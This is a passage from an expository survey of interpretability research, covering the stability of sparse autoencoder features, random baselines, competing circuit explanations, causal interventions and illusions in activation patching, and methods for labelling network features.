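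The two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. The two trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

The labels of the unshared latents scored lower on average, but some scored very well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its partner in the other SAE had an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10. Researchers who train only one SAE will probably miss interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

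A realist can reply that the network has far more features than any of these SAEs has latents, so each run finds a different sample. But if each run sampled at random from a fixed set of features, larger SAEs should overlap more. Two samples of 10,000 from a set of 100,000 share about a tenth of their members, while two samples of 50,000 share about half. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the number of latents grew. The realist could add that SAEs learn the most common features first and differ mainly over rare ones. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the latents that fired least often were usually not shared between runs.

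The overlap also depends on training. It rose with longer training, and SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-k ones. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty had found that over 90% of latents appeared in both runs. But agreement between runs doesn't prove the realist right, since two SAEs with the same penalty might both learn "blue square".

### Comparisons with random SAEs and random networks

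An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features that make them up, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found only 3), while the fourth, the Top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-k SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

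The realist is right in this experiment because the features were built in, but most of the SAEs miss them. Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check for those models. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, reasoning that these should score much lower than fully trained SAEs on a test of meaningful features. The table shows averages over three runs for SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. As before, eᵢ is a latent's encoder weights and dᵢ is its decoder direction.

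| SAE | Random part | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each dᵢ keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Every dᵢ | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Every eᵢ | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures how accurately the single most useful latent separates texts by a property such as sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

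The soft-frozen SAE's labels also scored nearly as well as the trained SAE's, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90. In the frozen-encoder SAE, random weights and a learned threshold determine which inputs each latent responds to. Even so, roughly 30% of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Labels for the partly random SAEs included "words expressing kindness" and terms for measurements.

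The large number of latents is part of the explanation. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the probing test uses the best one. The editing test also trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so it can use directions that mean little individually.

However, the baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to something learned, the probing score fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can also still learn what each latent responds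 to.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The editing test was weak, however. Its score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In two of the three layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

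These results therefore show that a high score is poor evidence of real features, but they don't show that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the difference in scores on each test. Even a large difference would leave some questions open. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

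Researchers can also train the SAE normally, but on a network with randomised weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, SAEs for the random networks had label scores and reconstruction errors similar to those for trained networks. An untrained network's activations still carry information about its input, so a latent could fire on one particular word and receive a good label without reflecting anything the network had learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract features are.

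### Controlling false discoveries

A random baseline helps researchers judge an SAE as a whole but doesn't show which of its latents to trust. If they search thousands of latents for a link with some property, chance alone will produce many apparent matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

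For every latent, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the latents but carry no extra information about the property. A classifier then predicts the property from the latents and knockoffs together, giving latent j the weight βⱼ and its knockoff the weight β̃ⱼ. The latent's lead over its knockoff is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least t therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least t. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method picks the smallest t for which

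(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 can have lost by that margin.

Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test only measures whether a latent helps predict sentiment when the other latents are available. A perfect detector of French text would fail, and a latent with random encoder weights could pass if it happened to respond to praise. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE latents are usually zero on most inputs. Knockoffs can make a claim that a latent tracks a named property more reliable,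 but they can't show that the latent is one of the network's own units.

### Many explanations of one small network

Other methods also produce rival explanations, so giving up SAEs wouldn't remove the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat the problem as one of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the field's own standards rule out every incompatible alternative. They tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough that nearly every candidate could be checked.

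One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it might check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then assigned logical steps to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of about 536 assignments that fitted its activations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps shows that such matches are easy to find if any map is allowed,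 but here the researchers searched only over sets of neurons.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network contains two separate routes to the same answer, a correct description should mention both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out alternatives. When the researchers trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. Large models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer valid explanations. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

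### Tests on pretrained models

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 model-question pairs. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

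Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each did so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs a new test. The experiment shows that a sufficient subset of neurons is not always the only one.

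In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The researchers studied five Pythia models on a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should predict D. They extracted 75 circuits using words from four frequency bands and a mixed sample.

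The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either. Two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%, so repeating the search accounted for most of the difference. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the circuits carry out one computation.

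They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. However, the study treats each attention head or MLP layer as a single unit, so it leaves open whether the features inside these components are unique.

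Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account. Using sentences like the earlier one that ends "Kristi gave it to", Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

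Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that many components in the early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that a few in the late layers were. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits also didn't seem to be different forms of one mechanism, since their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance.

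Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method, including what replaces a removed component and how to measure a circuit's success. Mahale's measures of success also differed in strictness. One rejected only 13 of 3,960 combinations, while another rejected 3,083, and circuits that passed the lenient measure made up 52% of those compared. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing good circuits with poor ones.

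The statements still disagreed 59.4% of the time when the measure of success was held fixed, so uneven standards don't explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible, the statements disagreed 27.1% of the time. Circuits of a given size were more consistent than random ones, so the searches found something about the model. But both studies warn against treating the result of a single search as the mechanism.

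### Pluralism and pragmatism

Williams and colleagues question the realist assumption that a network has one correct set of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing by describing how ion channels open. On this pluralist view, a latent for base64 and latents for its letters and digits describe the same network at different levels of detail, so feature splitting is not a defect. The best choice depends on whether someone wants to predict, control or understand the network's behaviour.

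Pluralists concede that "What are this network's features?" has no complete answer until someone specifies a purpose. They still hold that some answers are better than others, since an account at any level can be false. Their reply works less well when two SAEs differ only in their random seed. Cells are parts of organs, but latents from two SAEs of the same size need not fit together in this way, and nobody chooses a seed to suit a purpose. Méloux and colleagues also found incompatible explanations even after fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the rules for simplifying it.

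The pragmatic reply is to judge features by what people can do with them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and using the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar defence of distributed alignment search, which critics said can misrepresent a network's mechanism. Its defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

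This reply gives up more than pluralism does. A pragmatist can say that a latent is useful for detecting legal citations, but not that the network has a unit for them. Nor can a pragmatist use a list of features to certify that a model will never lie, because a useful list may be incomplete. Usefulness also has to be judged against alternatives. In some tests, SAEs with random parts worked almost as well for probing and editing as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite other work in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs on practical tasks. A pragmatist should therefore prefer whichever tool works best, even if it doesn't involve features.

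### Evidence that would decide the matter

If realism is true, independent methods should converge as researchers improve them. The evidence so far is mixed, because SAEs trained with different seeds learn more similar features when trained for longer but less similar features when they are larger. To support realism, convergence would also have to be stronger for trained networks than for randomly initialized ones. Otherwise, it would be weak evidence about what training had produced.

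Researchers could also build networks whose features they know in advance and check whether a method recovers those features and no others. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used are a first step, but they included no correlations between features. Success on artificial activations also doesn't guarantee success on real models. The Top-k SAE recovered nearly all the features in the simplest artificial case, but on Gemma its partly random versions performed nearly as well as the fully trained one.

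A more direct test would be to take two rival sets of features that both pass the existing checks and look for an intervention on which they predict different outputs. If one set made better predictions across many tasks, the realist would have a reason to prefer it. If each did better on different tasks, that would favour the pluralist. The sceptic would gain support if a partly random SAE predicted as well as either. If no possible intervention separated the two sets, they would be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite as theories that describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Realists could still insist that one set was correct, but they could not determine which by experiment.

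## Whether an intervention shows what a feature means

Suppose researchers agreed on one set of features for a chatbot and found that amplifying one of them made the chatbot refuse requests. This would show that the feature affects refusal, but not what it represents. It might represent "this request is harmful" or "the reply will be a refusal", and amplifying it could produce refusals in either case. Researchers disagree about whether such experiments can reveal a feature's meaning or only its effect on the model's behavior.

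### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. The table applies the ladder to refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

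| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
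| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Let h be the activation and let y indicate whether the model refuses. The two are associated if p(y given h) differs from p(y). Intervening gives p(y given do(h = h′)), where "do" means that researchers set the activation to h′ themselves. The activation can predict refusal even if changing it has no effect on refusal. This could happen if, for example, an earlier layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons and affects h and refusal by separate routes.

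*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that small models trained on sequences of brackets contained information about distance that their predictions did not depend on. A probe could read this information from certain directions in the activations, but removing two, four or eight of these directions hardly affected the models' accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially.

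Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching does not reach the third rung of Pearl's ladder, counterfactuals, either. In his method for counterfactuals, we infer from the actual run what should stay fixed, change one variable, and work out what would have followed. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the activation for "The Colosseum is in". Patching makes this change, but Joshi and colleagues say we also need a causal model of what stays fixed.

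This requirement seems too strict for questions about raw activations. Apart from the random choice of words, a network computes the same thing every time, so we can answer these questions by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed. The requirement matters more for questions about concepts. To say what the chatbot would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, we need to know which other activations would also have been different. Joshi and colleagues do not settle when patching and counterfactual reasoning agree in language models.

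They also compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as going beyond that evidence. That share depends on which rungs the researchers assigned to verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

### Six levels of claim

Unlike Pearl's rungs, the six levels that Shi and colleagues propose distinguish finding the right direction from finding one that happens to work. The table gives one possible test for each level.

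| Level | Claim | A test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | A decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover the feature accurately | A linear probe meets a fixed error limit on new inputs |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction | The method recovers directions that researchers planted in artificial data |
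| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstructed activation can replace the original | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation or steering changes the behaviour, and the intermediate steps change as claimed |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains how the network computes | It predicts the results of interventions that researchers did not use to build it |

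Success at level 3 does not guarantee success at level 5. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bal (2026) matched 22 artificial features to SAE directions with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of the matching latents in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 in a damaged one, never activated when their feature was present. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, even if its direction is almost exactly right.

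In a level 5 experiment on refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions without a mistake. When researchers added a harmful intent to the questions, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Steering a single refusal latent in the negative direction restored accuracy to 93%. The latent clearly affects how Claude handles these questions, but the researchers measured accuracy rather than refusal and did not test widely for side effects. The result also leaves open whether the latent means "this request is harmful" or "the reply will be a refusal".

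### Patching through an inactive pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies its input. It turns the number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5.

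| Patched from the second run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the first two units. Its strength rises from 1/√2 in the first run to 5/√2 in the second, entirely because of the disconnected unit. Patching adds the difference, 4/√2, along the direction, which raises both units by 2. The dormant unit, now at 2, adds 4 to the output. From the output alone, we might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

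Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The model partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP layer.

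The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average, which is the intended effect. Below zero, the patch increased the right name's lead.

| Patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
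| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues called it an illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and they considered it faithful to the model's computation. They expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers. The MLP layer in this experiment has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected.

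Researchers can change what a model says about the Eiffel Tower by adjusting the weights of one layer, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the copying network, which plainly carries the signal. Its direction is

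(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so it also fails, but by less. If we instead rescale each remaining part to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both directions give 5. Either way, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network.

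Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that real representations will often have a disconnected part, because inputs make activations vary in many directions and nothing keeps that variation out of the directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that their labels are artificial in the copying network, because rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But they argued that in a real model, this rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

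The two groups also disagree about the results for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The original paper had argued that a partial effect matters because several components often contribute to one answer. On an average sentence, GPT-2 assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Reducing the gap between their logits by 46.7% would lower this ratio to between 6 and 7, a large change even though the answer stays the same.

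Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat one answer, and many directions could do that. Researchers should train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. In GPT-2's MLP layer, patching the direction reduced the gap by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly widened it. This supports the suspicion that the network doesn't normally produce the direction's effect. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. And in the copying network, patching the "illusory" direction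 has the same effect as patching all three units. An effect larger than that of the whole activation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably distinguish illusory directions from faithful ones.

Despite the dispute, both groups place the information about name order in the residual stream after the same layer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their directions changed 70% of answers there and 4% in the MLP layer. Training a direction to have a large effect encourages the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for parts of the activation that vary almost independently of one another, so values from two runs should combine without producing an unusual activation.

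### Activations outside their normal range

In the copying network, every normal activation has the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produced (3, 2, 1), and patching the genuine unit produced (1, 0, 5). No input could produce either activation. The second patch did no harm, because the first unit doesn't affect the output. An abnormal activation is a problem only if later layers respond to what is abnormal about it.

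*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or part of a network that is inactive on normal activations in a given context but affects behaviour during an intervention. Hidden pathways are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows where they are. So Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in pretrained language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu knew which interventions relied on them.

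On a task about gender, when distributed alignment search succeeded, the planted pathways accounted for most of the effect 81% to 100% of the time. When Liu prevented the search from using the directions that really carried the information, it still succeeded, mostly through planted pathways. The search is trained only to produce the right output, so it uses any route that works. These figures don't measure how often natural hidden pathways cause the same problem, since Liu put the planted ones where the search could easily find them.

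Liu also developed a test to detect successes that come from the wrong mechanism. Given one such success and one genuine success, both chosen at random, the test ranked the wrong-mechanism success higher with a probability of 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the model. Guessing would give 0.5. The test works this well when the wrong mechanism's pathway pushes individual units outside their normal range, so it might miss a pathway spread thinly over many units.

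Strong steering can also damage a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe tests by Cassano and colleagues (2026) of methods that stop image generators from drawing a chosen concept. These methods set the concept's SAE latents to negative multiples of their usual strength. At a typical setting, between 44.7% and 100% of the activations had sizes outside the normal range, and 43% to 61% of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% for the unmodified generators. The latents had still located the concept well enough, since one method's rate of flawed images fell from 57% to 16.3% when the researchers used the latents only to find the relevant parts of the image and replaced those parts in another way.

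### Features that are easy to label and features that steer

If a good label captures what a feature does, SAEs with better labels should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could use labels to predict when latents fire. For the steering score, a judge model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score from 0 to 2.

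Kendall's τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Over all 90 SAEs, it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token (τ = 0.54). Among SAEs with about 520 active latents, τ was −0.22, which could easily be chance. Within groups of similar sparsity, τ averaged 0.165, and the confidence interval included zero. So part of the overall correlation may arise because sparse SAEs tend to do better on both scores.

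Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This at least doubled the average steering score for each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B. The size of the improvement had almost no relation to interpretability (τ = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is wider for the best steering features. But this correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final score, and an SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve. The correlation therefore doesn't show that interpretable SAEs steer no better once latents are selected this way.

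Results from AxBench, the steering benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, show a more direct gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. One simple method subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Shi and colleagues report that this method and a light form of fine-tuning were statistically tied at detecting concepts. But at steering, the simple method scored 0.239 and fine-tuning scored 0.543. SAE latents scored 0.165, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

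Poor labels explain some of the SAEs' low score. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with supervised labelling and selection, the SAEs scored close to a standard fine-tuning method, but still below prompting. In other cases the difficulty lies in the model. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) could detect both age and disease in models of electrical brain recordings, but the two were so entangled that suppressing one also suppressed the other.

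Another reason for the gap is that much of an activation may have little effect on the output. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from how strongly changes in the activation affect the model's chance of producing that token now or later. The best 16 of these directions typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's vector. Replacing this part of the vector with the same part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, while replacing the rest did so on 5%. Some advantage is expected because the researchers computed the directions from their effects on outputs, but the size of the difference suggests that an SAE could reconstruct most of an activation and still miss the part that matters for controlling the output.

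### The best case for interventions

An interventionist can accept all these results and still hold that interventions reveal what a feature means, as long as we look at a pattern of effects instead of a single one. For example, the two candidate meanings of the chatbot's refusal feature lead to different predictions. If the feature represents "this request is harmful", amplifying it on a harmless request should make the chatbot describe the request as harmful when asked. If it represents "the reply will be a refusal", the chatbot should refuse but still describe the request as harmless. Ablation and patching, at strengths the feature normally reaches, should support the same interpretation.

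The name-order result in GPT-2 comes close to this standard. Makelov and colleagues found one direction by training it to change the output. They calculated another from how the later attention heads respond, without training on the output, and patching along this second direction reduced the gap by 111.5%. A hidden pathway is less likely to explain the result when two such different methods agree. The Dallas experiment set features to negative values, which are outside their normal range, but it also produced a specific answer, "Sacramento", that damage to the model would hardly explain.

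People can also use the meanings of features to predict the effects of interventions. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the right answer perfectly. A person then examined the 67 SAE latents that mattered most to the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents didn't improve it. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. But the person knew that gender was the problem, and the experiment tested a whole group of latents rather than the meaning of each.

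Predictions about individual latents are much less accurate. In a preliminary test from May 2026, a language model had to choose which of three to five similar latents would steer a prompt in a given way. Researchers scored the rank it gave the correct latent, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given only the latents' top activating examples, the model scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. This information about causes and effects helped, but most of the error remained. The test covered only ten groups of latents.

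To vindicate the interventionist, researchers would need much better results on a stricter version of this test. They would pick features at random, rather than choosing promising ones, and use one set of interventions to decide what each feature represents. They would then predict the results of different interventions on new prompts, especially prompts for which rival meanings predict different results. They would keep activations within their normal range and plant hidden pathways to check that the method could detect them. If the proposed meanings predicted the results much better than their rivals, the interventions would have shown something about what the features mean, not just that they matter. A critic could still ask which of a feature's firings are errors, since that also depends on what the feature is for. But if labels such as "harmful request" and "refusal" predicted the new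 results equally well, the interventions would not have shown which of them the feature represents.

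## Features for which no word exists

Testing whether a feature means "harmful request" or "refusal" makes sense only if one of those labels fits. The feature might respond to something people have never had a reason to name, and then both labels would be wrong. Some researchers expect that a longer description in ordinary words will be enough. Others expect that people will have to learn new concepts from networks, along with new words for them.

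A feature can lack a label for several reasons. Researchers may know a suitable word but not have thought of it. A phrase such as "dog on grass" may describe the feature adequately even though no single word does. Existing vocabulary fails only in the third case, where people lack the concept, so no phrase they already understand would let them recognise new examples of the feature.

### From fixed lists to free descriptions

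Early methods for naming features could not find anything outside a list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit of an image network, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the places marked for each concept:

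score = area in both / area in either

The unit got the label with the highest score if that score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two 100-pixel regions that share only 8 pixels pass it.

Every label was an English word, and the list ignored distinctions such as left and right, so no label could express "dog on grass" or "left side of a wheel". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects a familiar concept scores badly if the concept is not on the list. Among units that people could interpret in one network, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where units respond to simple patterns. They accepted 91% of labels written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first. One unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk".

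The fixed list did make comparisons easy. When the researchers rotated a layer's axes at random, which leaves its information unchanged, the number of different concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. In that network, single neurons matched English words much better than random directions did.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users supply a concept as a set of pictures. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user of their method, TCAV, collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction v at right angles to its boundary stands for the concept. TCAV then measures whether a small step along v would raise the "zebra" score s:

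sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

Here h is the activation for a zebra picture, and ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of h. The result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

A TCAV user can define a concept with examples instead of a word, but must already have the concept in mind. The method produces a direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. Examples can also convey more than the user intended. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first.

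*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a description instead of testing a given concept. People first described what the 15 most activating image regions had in common for each of about 20,000 units. Two models trained on these descriptions then estimate how likely a person is to write the description d for a unit's regions E, and how likely for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of

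log p(d given E) − λ log p(d)

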